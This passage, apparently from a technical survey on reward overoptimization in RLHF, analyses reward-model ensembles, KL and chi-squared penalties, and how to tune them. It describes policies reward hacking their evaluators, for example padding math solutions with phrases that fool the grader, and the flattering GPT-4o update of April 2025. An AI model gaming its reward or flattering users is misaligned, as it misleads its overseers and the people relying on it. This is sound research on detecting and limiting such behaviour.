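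Evaluators from different developers can also fail together. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

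Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy had found wrong solutions to which most of the evaluators gave high probabilities. This happened even though averaging log-probabilities already penalizes a solution when one evaluator gives it a very low probability. If three evaluators give a solution 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average is −1.16, far below the −0.11 for a solution that all four rate at 90%.

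Giving the evaluator some correct answers worked better than adding more evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain these results by splitting the error into two parts. Let q be a response's true reward. Reward model j gives it the score

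rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

where bⱼ is a constant for the prompt and eⱼ is an error that varies between responses and averages zero. The constants don't affect which response a single model prefers, but they can make models appear to disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models to keep the scores in each pair close to a sum of zero for this reason. Assume that the developer has removed any differences between the constants.

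Suppose there are J reward models, each with error variance σ², and that the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error ē comes from J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

Var(ē) = σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Disagreement D is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. The true reward cancels out of it, so D equals the average of eⱼ² minus ē². Its expected value is therefore whatever the average error leaves over:

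E[D] = σ² − Var(ē) = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

If each reward model's error variance σ² is fixed, any increase in the error variance of their mean reduces the expected disagreement by the same amount. Suppose there are five reward models, each with an error variance of 1. If their errors are uncorrelated, the mean's error variance is 0.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the mean's error variance rises to 0.68 and the expected disagreement falls to 0.32, so the models disagree less than half as much even though their mean is much less reliable.

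Adding more models doesn't solve this, because the variance of the mean can't fall below ρσ². At ρ = 0.6, five models are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 · 0.6), or about 1.5, independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.7. The errors of the nine models in Kohli's panel had an average correlation of 0.39, so the same formula gives the panel 2.2 effective votes.

Selection then turns this variance into overstatement, the amount by which the chosen response's score exceeds its true reward. Suppose a developer keeps the response with the highest mean score out of n. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and v is the variance of the mean's error, Afrin and Shihab show that

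expected overstatement ≤ √(2v · log n)

plus the average prompt constant, which is the same for every response. To derive this, note that exp(t · the largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t · error) over all n responses, for any positive t. Taking expectations and logarithms limits the expected largest error to (log n)/t + tv/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 log n / v).

The table gives the limit for five reward models at n = 64. Its last column gives the actual expected overstatement if true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, and the true rewards have a variance of 1.

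| Error correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Limit on overstatement | Overstatement in the normal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.91 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 2.38 | 1.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.77 | 1.56 |

The limit on overstatement is loose, but the actual overstatement grows even faster than the limit as correlation rises, nearly tripling between ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.6. Not picking the best of the 64 responses loses at most twice this limit in true reward.

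In this normal case, disagreement doesn't help compare responses either. If every pair of models has the same correlation, the mean's error is uncorrelated with each model's deviation from the mean, and because the errors are normal, the two are independent. A response with high disagreement is then no more likely to be overrated than one with low disagreement, and any λ above zero only adds noise. A variance penalty can help only if errors are larger on some responses than on others, and disagreement is also larger on those responses.

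### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the reward models' scores can recover the shared part of the error unless the developer makes further assumptions. Take any function h of the response that averages zero over the candidates. Add h to the true reward and subtract it from every model's error:

q′ = q + h and eⱼ′ = eⱼ − h

Each score is unchanged, because (q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h) = q + bⱼ + eⱼ. The differences between models are unchanged too. But the mean's error has changed from ē to ē − h. The two situations have different true rewards but the same scores, so any statistic computed from the scores is the same in both.

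In the three-response example, suppose five reward models all give C a score of 2.0. C might deserve 2.0, or it might deserve −1.0 and all five models overrated it by 3. (Shifting all the true rewards for the prompt by a small constant makes h average zero.) Even if a hundred reward models gave C the same score, the developer could not tell which was the case.

The result doesn't rule out learning about shared error by assuming something about its form. For example, a developer might assume that length affects scores but not quality, and estimate how much every model rewards length. The assumption has to come from outside the ensemble, and if people wanted longer answers, correcting the scores for length would remove real differences in quality.

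### Measuring shared error with outside judges

A more direct approach is to compare the ensemble with an outside judge, such as a stronger reward model. But the judge also makes mistakes. If its score is q + η, the developer observes eⱼ − η rather than the error eⱼ. Because −η appears in every model's estimated error, the judge's noise looks exactly like an error that all the reward models share.

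If a developer estimates the errors of the same five uncorrelated reward models using an outside judge whose noise has a variance of 0.5, the noise adds 0.5 to each model's estimated error variance and to each covariance. The models' errors then appear to have a correlation of 0.33, and the variance of the mean's error appears to be 0.7 instead of 0.2. Disagreement stays at 0.8 because the judge's noise cancels when the developer compares the reward models with each other.

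Two outside judges can correct this. The developer subtracts each judge's score from the ensemble mean and calculates the covariance between the two differences:

Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē)

This holds if η₁ and η₂ are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors, because every other term then averages to zero. Afrin and Shihab ran a simulation with a true variance of 0.625 and gave each outside judge noise with a variance of 1. The estimate was 1.626 with one judge and 0.623 with two.

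Independence is hard to get when all the available judges are language models. Suppose the five reward models have a correlation of 0.6, entirely because of one shared error, and both outside judges make that error too. The shared error then cancels from both differences, and the estimate is 0.08 when the true value is 0.68. The ensemble would appear more reliable than five independent reward models. If instead the outside judges share errors only with each other, the estimate is too high.

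Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral, and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two reward models that both track quality and make independent errors should agree more often than not, so the correction's assumptions probably fail on open-ended prompts, where preference training most needs them to hold. An exact answer checker is better than either model, but it works only for tasks with known answers.

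A small sample can also make the two-judge estimate too imprecise to be useful. Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed limit on overstatement from the estimate and applied it to GSM8K, with an answer checker as one of the judges. They used one pair of responses from each of 80 prompts. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the limit was no tighter than the range of the scores. They calculate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

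### When disagreement does help

The trade-off between disagreement and risk assumes that the total error variance is fixed, but in practice it can vary a great deal between responses. In the ensemble with a correlation of 0.6, each model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance 0.6 and an independent part with variance 0.4. If the independent part has a variance of 2 for an unusual response, expected disagreement rises from 0.32 to 1.6, and the variance of the error in the mean score rises from 0.68 to 1.0. High scores for such responses are more likely to be flukes, so it makes sense to mark them down.

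Eisenstein and colleagues found that as PPO trained a policy on one reward model, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's responses, especially when β was small and the models had different pretraining. The policy was exploiting errors specific to the model it was trained on, and comparing that model with others could reveal them. This fits Coste and colleagues' finding that a variance penalty let them use a much smaller β.

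When reward models are built on different pretrained models, more of their errors should be specific to one model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings.

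Reward models in an ensemble that includes both bases will disagree about such answers, so penalizing disagreement can keep the policy from adopting either base's preference. If every model were built on Llama, they would tend to share its preference, leaving little disagreement to penalize. But neither preference is necessarily a mistake, and the penalty would discourage both kinds of answers.

Kohli's results suggest that using models from different families reduces shared errors only slightly. Pairs of models from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the number of effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9. This doesn't contradict Eisenstein and colleagues, who compared reward models that started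 from the same pretrained weights with ones that didn't. Separate pretraining removes the similarity caused by shared weights, but models can still err in similar ways because of shared training text, similar preference data or questions that are hard for every model.

### What this means for λ

The formulas show why a λ that works for one ensemble may not suit another. A developer who wants to penalise the variance of the mean's error, but can measure only disagreement, would have to multiply λ by

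Var(ē) / E[D] = [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / [(J − 1)(1 − ρ)]

For five reward models, this factor is 0.25 at ρ = 0 and 2.1 at ρ = 0.6. If β is 0.2, the rule λ = 1/(2β) gives 2.5, and the adjusted values of λ would be 0.6 and 5.3. The developer can't determine ρ from the scores alone, so choosing between these values requires trusted labels. The conversion also assumes the same correlation for every response, and no multiplier helps with a response that all the models overrate equally.

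A large λ can even favour shared errors, because it lowers the scores of good responses on which the models disagree but not of bad responses that they all overrate. Raising λ when there are signs of overoptimization is therefore a mistake if the cause is a behaviour that every reward model overrates. In that case, the developer needs a different reward or some other restraint on the policy.

A developer who penalizes disagreement between reward models cannot treat low disagreement as a sign of safety. Coste and colleagues' variance penalty kept disagreement nearly flat during PPO, but a policy can keep it flat either by avoiding errors or by moving towards errors that all the models share.

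Direct tests suggest that the choice of λ often matters less than averaging. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models from three families to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. The best single model picked a correct answer for 9 problems, and the plain mean of all five did so for 12. Adding a penalty for disagreement, with its weight λ tuned on separate problems, raised the count to 13. Only 3% of the answers were correct, so these counts can't rule out a modest benefit from the penalty. In Wang, Liu and Blanchet's benchmark, the variance penalty also gained little over the ensemble mean.

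Before tuning λ, a developer can check how many errors changing it could affect. *RewardUQ* gives each response an interval around its score and calls a comparison confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The share of comparisons that are confident but wrong directly measures the errors that disagreement misses. Measuring this share requires trusted labels, and the responses compared should come from the trained policy, not the reference model.

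## Whether distance from the reference model tracks reward error

Drift is the other warning sign that a developer can compute without labels. KL penalties and drift-based radii both rely on the assumption that the reward model's error on the policy's responses is small when KL is small and grows with KL. This is plausible on average, because raters mostly compared responses that the reference model might have written, but it has to hold for the policy that training produces. Training favours responses that the reward model scores too highly, so the error can be large even when KL is small.

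### Large errors at almost no drift

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the error can be enormous while KL is close to zero. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how quickly very large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

exp(s · x) · P(value > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every s > 0

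If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed on the reference model's responses, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model in KL divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can't move its average far from the reference model's, so almost all of such a policy's high proxy reward is error.

The proof moves a little probability onto the responses with the most extreme scores. For example, suppose that errors above x have probability 1/x³ under the reference model, for any x of at least 1, and that the error is independent of the true reward. A policy takes the responses with errors above a threshold t and raises their total probability from p₀ = 1/t³ to p₁ = 1/√t, scaling down all other responses evenly. Errors above t average 1.5t, so the average proxy reward rises by about 1.5√t. The drift is

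KL = p₁ · log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) · log[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

| Threshold t | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the policy | Rise in proxy reward | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 15 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 150 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001 | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

The true reward is the same in every row. In the last row, the policy makes the extreme responses 10²⁰ times more likely, but the natural logarithm of that ratio is only 46, and it applies to one response in 10,000.

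Suppose instead that the tails are exponential, so errors above x have probability exp(−x). Raising the probability of errors above 100 to 10% then adds 10 points of proxy reward and 9.7 nats of drift. That is about one nat per point, so a β slightly above 1 makes the penalty larger than the gain. With heavy tails, the penalised objective has no maximum however large β is, and the unknown constant in the Donsker–Varadhan rule for tying the radius to drift is infinite.

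A language model can write only finitely many responses up to a given length, so its rewards are bounded and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL, which allows real improvement. They are more worried about methods that hold KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. Once KL can't rise, the policy can still earn more proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme while its other responses get worse.

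### When the error does no harm

The KL penalty works well if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Let q be the true reward and e the error. The ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by

exp((q + e)/β) = exp(q/β) · exp(e/β)

and, because e is independent of q, the second factor doesn't change how q is distributed. The policy therefore gets the same average true reward as if it had trained on the true reward at the same β. The error only wastes drift. If q and e are both normal with variance 1 and β is 0.5, the true reward rises by 2 points at a drift of 4 nats, whereas a perfect reward model would need only 2 nats.

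It is doubtful that a reward model's errors are independent of a response's true quality. The gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments eventually fell, which light-tailed, independent errors can't explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect the features that inflate a score also tend to make the response worse.

Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can block improvement. In an example from their paper, the true reward is normal with variance 1, and the error has variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle range. Selecting for ever higher scores brings the true reward to 1 and no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the noisy range a higher true reward still makes a high score more likely.)

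### The tails of two real reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

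Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring text with a method designed to find jailbreaks. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own responses, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would drift by

0.01 · (1,339.7 + log 0.01) = 13.35 nats

and gain only 0.026 points. Best-of-n would reach the same drift at an n of about 1.7 million. For this reward model, the exploit in the theorem is a very poor bargain.

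The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and the tests measured the tails of the reward rather than the tails of its error. Still, the results suggest that the overoptimization people usually see comes from errors that depend on quality and appear at moderate drift, not from extreme scores at almost no drift.

### Equal drift, different outcomes

Even at moderate drift, KL is a poor measure of how much of the policy's reward is error. In the three-response example, a policy that writes A 97.5% of the time and C 2.5% has drifted 0.72 nats and has an expected true reward of 0.95. The KL-penalised policy at β = 0.24 has drifted 0.73 nats, but it writes C 17% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.59. The first policy's drift comes from replacing B with A, while much of the second's comes from shifting probability to C.

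The Pythia runs in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* show the same mismatch between models of different sizes. The 2.8-billion-parameter model collapsed, although its drift from the reference model was similar to that of models that stayed stable. The runs replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. The 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models trained stably at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized at that rate and at half of it, with all six bonus sizes.

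Each setting had only one run, so chance may explain why the middle model failed. The runs are also not evidence against the KL penalty, because with a penalty of β = 0.05, training was stable for the two larger models at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate at which the 2.8-billion-parameter model had failed. The penalty pulls the policy back more strongly as it drifts, while the bonus for variety increases as the policy's responses become less probable. The experiments therefore support using KL to restrain the policy more than using it to measure reward error.

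### Setting a penalty from a correlation

One response to these problems is to choose a divergence that reacts more strongly to rare responses. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x)² / π_ref(y | x) − 1

The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio π/π_ref over the policy's responses, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. In the heavy-tailed table, KL falls towards zero while the square root of χ² rises from 100 to 100 million.

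Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive the strength of this penalty from how well the proxy reward tracks the true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between the two over the reference model's responses, and let σ and σ_true be their standard deviations there. For every policy that writes only responses the reference model could write,

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (proxy gain)/σ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

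If we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for is the proxy minus ρ times the true reward. Its variance on the reference model's responses is 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can't raise the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times √χ².

Maximising the right-hand side gives the rule

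maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − σ√(1 − ρ²) · √χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient replaces β, and the developer calculates it instead of searching for it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve for the exact worst case over all rewards with correlation ρ. Their coefficient, √(1 − ρ²)/ρ in units of σ, multiplies √(χ² − g²), where g is the proxy gain divided by σ.

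| Correlation ρ | Laidlaw and colleagues' coefficient | Liu, Sun and Zheng's coefficient | Drift beyond which neither can guarantee a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.436σ | 0.484σ | 3.7 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.866σ | 1.732σ | 1.7 nats |

As the correlation approaches zero, the first coefficient levels off at σ and the second grows without limit. But both bounds become positive when g exceeds √((1 − ρ²) · χ²).

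The last column assumes that proxy scores are normally distributed. A drift of K nats can then raise the average proxy reward by at most σ√(2K), but it makes χ² at least exp(K) − 1, which soon outgrows that maximum gain. In Wang, Liu and Blanchet's benchmark, the methods reached their best gold scores at drifts of 27 to 45 nats, where the guarantee would require an almost perfect correlation.

The rule can work very well when drift is small. In the three-response example, ρ is 0.756 and σ is 0.158, so Laidlaw and colleagues' coefficient is 0.104. This produces the policy described earlier, which chooses A 97.5% of the time and has a true reward of 0.95. The best β gave a true reward of only 0.825.

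But the developer has to know ρ, and estimating it requires true rewards for a sample of the reference model's responses. About 14% of samples of 1,000 responses miss C and contain only A and B. In those samples, the proxy and true rewards correlate perfectly, so the coefficient is zero and the policy always writes C.

The experiments didn't set the penalty from a measured correlation either. For RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues tried coefficients from σ down to 0.0001σ and reported results for the one that gave the highest true reward. They used a larger reward model as the true reward. The median over five seeds was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 without a penalty. Using a penalty mattered far more than the choice of divergence, and the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

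Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the correlation. They trained a policy for each of several values and chose the value whose policy had the best worst-case return. This was 0.4 for RLHF and between 0.3 and 0.9 in four other environments.

What a penalty compares can matter more than which divergence it uses. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but led to dangerous glucose levels. The best KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. A KL penalty on the combinations of situation and action that the policy reached gave −48,900, and a chi-squared penalty on the same combinations gave −47,600. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues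 expect them to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

### Chi-squared penalties in DPO and a cap on the ratio

Huang and colleagues brought the chi-squared penalty to DPO in 2024 with a method called chi-squared preference optimization. It replaces DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), with

β · [π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)]

Under DPO, a response must have a reward 4.6β higher than another's to become 100 times as likely as under the reference model while the other's probability stays the same. Under the new formula, the difference must be 103.6β, so a moderate overestimate of reward can't make a rare response common. The theoretical guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy the developer hopes to match, and the developer still has to choose β. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* also reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method's results.

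A stricter option is to cap the ratio itself, so that no response can become more than k times as likely as it is under the reference model. The average size of the error then can't exceed k times its average on the reference model's responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post, points out that a cap still gives positive true reward when errors are heavy-tailed. In the three-response example, the policy with the highest proxy reward has a true reward of 0.992 under a cap of 2, 0.96 under a cap of 10, and 0.60 under a cap of 100.

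The cap is harder to use on long text. Making each token in a 100-token response 10% more likely multiplies the probability of the whole response by almost 14,000. A cap low enough to exclude C could therefore also exclude ordinary improvements in style.

### Looking for unfamiliar responses

All these penalties measure distance from the reference model, but a reward model is accurate where it has training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore penalise the policy for leaving that data. Their method, BSPO, also trains the reward model to predict the next token of responses in the preference dataset. BSPO treats a token with zero predicted probability as unsupported and assigns it the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values, so the policy can move far from the reference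 model without a penalty as long as it stays within the data.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the proxy reward model was more accurate on supported responses. They paired responses generated during training with responses from the starting model, then compared the proxy's rankings with those of an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued, so part of this difference may come from other changes in the policy. In their training runs, BSPO kept improving the gold score at KL values where policies trained with ordinary KL penalties had begun to overoptimize.

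BSPO replaces β with a cutoff. A network almost never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, so the developer must choose the probability below which a token counts as unsupported. In the three-response example, a cutoff below 0.2% would allow C, while a higher one would exclude it along with any good response that is equally rare. BSPO's advantage also may not carry over to other settings, since its peak gold gain in Wang, Liu and Blanchet's benchmark was lower than uncorrected GRPO's.

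*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses the reward model's internal features to detect unfamiliar responses. It measures how far each response's features are from those of the starting model's responses, the same distance that its penalty uses. Assuming that the features follow a normal distribution, it converts the squared distance to a p-value, the probability that a response from the starting model would be at least that far away. It flags responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01, and a developer can track the share flagged during training to tune settings or decide when to stop.

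With two features, the p-value is exp(−d²/2), where d² is the squared distance, so a detector with a p-value threshold of 0.01 flags any response with d² above 9.21. If the normality assumption is correct, it flags 1% of the starting model's responses. A rise to 10% or 20% during training would be a reason to stop. The developer has to choose both the p-value threshold and the share of flagged responses that ends training, but the p-value threshold has the same meaning for every reward model.

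Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model were clear outliers. But an outlier detector can also flag a good response of an unfamiliar kind, or miss an exploit whose features look normal. If the reward model can't distinguish false statements from true ones, a policy that writes more false statements may not produce any outliers.

### What drift can warn of

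KL has practical advantages over all these replacements. The training software already has the probabilities needed to estimate it, so measuring it takes no labels, no extra network and almost no computation. KL is also easier to estimate than χ². A response that is e³⁰ times more likely under the policy adds 30 to the sum of log-ratios but about 10 trillion to the sum of ratios, so a few samples can dominate an estimate of χ². Laidlaw and colleagues themselves say that the KL penalty seems to work well for language models.

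The strongest argument for KL is that Gao and colleagues' empirical curves described gold scores well as a function of KL across many sizes of reward model. The heavy-tail theorem doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the worst policy at a given KL, whereas the curves describe the policies that a particular algorithm produced. A developer who has measured such a curve can use KL to tell when a similar run is approaching its peak. The Pythia results are a reason to measure again after changing the model's size or the training objective.

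Without a measured curve, KL only limits how much the policy's behaviour can have changed. By Pinsker's inequality, the frequency of any behaviour can't change by more than √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, a behaviour that appeared in 5% of the reference model's responses to a prompt can appear in at most 15% of the trained policy's. At 2 nats the limit is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out, and most RLHF runs reach a higher KL than that.

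Low drift from the reference model limits how often the policy does something new, but not how wrong the reward model is about it. If the true reward can vary by at most 10 points, a drift of 0.02 nats can't lower its average by more than 1 point. If there is no limit on how bad a response can be, rare responses can lower the average without limit, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that nothing can be guaranteed about a heavy-tailed true reward.

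A large KL is also ambiguous, because the policy's responses could be better or worse than the reference model's. Xu and colleagues' summaries, for example, were good at 114 nats. A large KL does mean that the reward model's accuracy on the reference model's responses is no longer good evidence of its accuracy on the policy's responses.

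## What the distrust setting can be tuned against

A developer has to try several distrust settings and score the resulting policies to compare them, because neither disagreement between reward models nor drift shows how wrong the reward model is about the trained policy's responses. The proxy reward is the easiest score to obtain, but it is always highest for the setting with the least distrust.

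### Why proxy reward rises as distrust falls

Write t for 1/β. The ideal policy gives each response the probability π = π_ref · exp(t · r)/Z. Differentiating with respect to t gives π · (r − E[r]), so lowering β makes a response more likely only if its proxy reward is above the policy's current average. The average proxy reward therefore changes at the rate

dE[r]/dt = Σ π · (r − E[r]) · r = E[r²] − E[r]² = Var(r)

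A variance is never negative, so lowering β never lowers the expected proxy reward, and it raises it as long as the policy still produces responses with different scores. In the three-response example, the variance is 0.03 at β = 1 and 0.25 at β = 0.2, so the proxy reward rises much faster at β = 0.2, where the true reward has already collapsed.

A similar argument covers λ and δ. Suppose training maximises R − λU, where R is the policy's average proxy reward and U is any penalty. Let policy 1 be the best policy at λ₁ and policy 2 the best at a smaller λ₂. Then

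R₁ − λ₁U₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁U₂ and R₂ − λ₂U₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂U₁

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₁ − λ₂)(U₂ − U₁) ≥ 0, so U₂ is at least as large as U₁. The right-hand inequality then implies that R₂ is at least as large as R₁. U can be the ensemble's variance. For the worst-case value rule, U is the largest probability that the policy gives to any response, and δ replaces λ. The regret rule has a different form, but at δ = 0 it maximises the proxy reward, so no positive δ can give a higher proxy reward.

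Comparing settings by their penalised or worst-case reward doesn't help either, because a larger λ or δ can only lower this reward for any given policy, so the best achievable value falls too.

A validation split scored by the same reward model doesn't help choose β either, because the derivative is a variance, and so can't be negative, on every prompt, including those not used in training. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs doesn't help because it doesn't depend on β.

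### How a judge's errors change the chosen setting

The developer needs a different judge, and every available judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge gives a response the score q + η, where q is the true reward and η is the judge's error. By the covariance rule given earlier for a trusted judge, the policy's average score from this judge changes with 1/β at the rate

Cov(q, r) + Cov(η, r)

The first term is zero where the true reward peaks. If the judge's errors are uncorrelated with the proxy reward among the policy's responses, the judge's average score peaks there too. Such a judge can be too harsh, too generous or erratic and still lead to the right setting, given enough scores to average out the noise. If its errors rise with the proxy reward, the developer will choose too small a β.

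In the three-response example, the proxy overrates the bad response C by 3.0. The table shows what happens if the judge also overrates C but is right about A and B.

| Judge's error on C | β with the highest judge score | True reward at that β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.825 |
| 0.75 | 0.465 | 0.821 |
| 1.5 | 0.325 | 0.776 |
| 3.0 | as small as possible | −1.0 |

Tuning the distrust setting against a judge that shares a quarter of the proxy's error loses almost no true reward, but tuning it against one that shares half of the error leads to a policy worse than the reference model, whose true reward is 0.796.

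An imperfect judge can therefore be very useful, but only if its errors are independent of the proxy's on the responses that the trained policies write. Testing the judge on the reference model's responses doesn't establish this. The developer also can't confirm independence from the scores alone, and the two-judge correction described earlier assumes it. The judge should only choose among a modest number of settings, because training on its scores or using it to search through hundreds of settings selects for its own errors.

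### Which errors each judge may share

A larger reward model trained on the same preferences can correct errors that come from the proxy's limited capacity, but it shares any error in the labels. If raters preferred confident answers whether or not they were right, both models will learn to overrate confidence. Setting a radius from a pilot comparison with a stronger reward model has the same weakness.

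A reward model from a different family, trained on different preferences, avoids some of these errors, but changing the family reduced shared errors only slightly in Kohli's panel.

A general language model prompted to act as a judge may never have seen the proxy's preference data, but it can still favor some of the same styles. It may also be less accurate than developers expect. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested judges and reward models on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Leaving out ties, a panel of language models agreed with the voters 68.6% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the best single reward model. On pairs of programs where only one was correct, Claude 3.5 chose the correct one 54% of the time, while a reward model with 8 billion parameters did so 74% of the time.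 The judge's prompt is also a setting to tune, because its wording affects accuracy. Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer to mathematics problems 86% of the time with one prompt and 63% with another.

Overoptimization happens mainly because a reward model extrapolates wrongly on unfamiliar text, a flaw human evaluators don't share. But they can have the same weaknesses as the raters who labelled the training data, such as missing a false claim that they have no time to check. Giving evaluators more time, sources or expertise than the original raters had should reduce these shared weaknesses.

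Outcomes after release come closest to what the developer cares about. But they arrive late, and the easiest ones to collect, such as clicks and ratings, may be the same signals used to build the reward.

### Validation signals in the GPT-4o release

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an example of that overlap. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward, and it also included those clicks among the metrics in its trial with users. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, both the reward and the trial metric rise. The trial could therefore show that users liked the model at first, but not whether their clicks were a poor goal.

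In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A trial that measures only immediate reactions would also miss these changes.

The other checks also missed the fault. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. Some expert testers worried about the model's tone and style but did not name sycophancy as the problem. Within two days of completing the rollout, OpenAI concluded from early use and internal signals that the behaviour was wrong. It has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

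Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known but missing test would have caught. The GPT-4o case looks like the second kind. Tuning β against the proxy alone is a failure of the first kind, because no calculation on the proxy's scores can separate real quality from error.

### Whether reward model accuracy predicts the result

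Developers would like to predict the outcome of each β setting without training and judging a policy for it, which is expensive. The reward model's accuracy isn't enough to choose β, because accuracy depends only on how the model ranks responses, while the effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models didn't produce better policies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same paper also found that the result of training depends on how much a reward model's scores vary across the policy's responses to a prompt. That fits the proof above, where proxy reward rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the scores.

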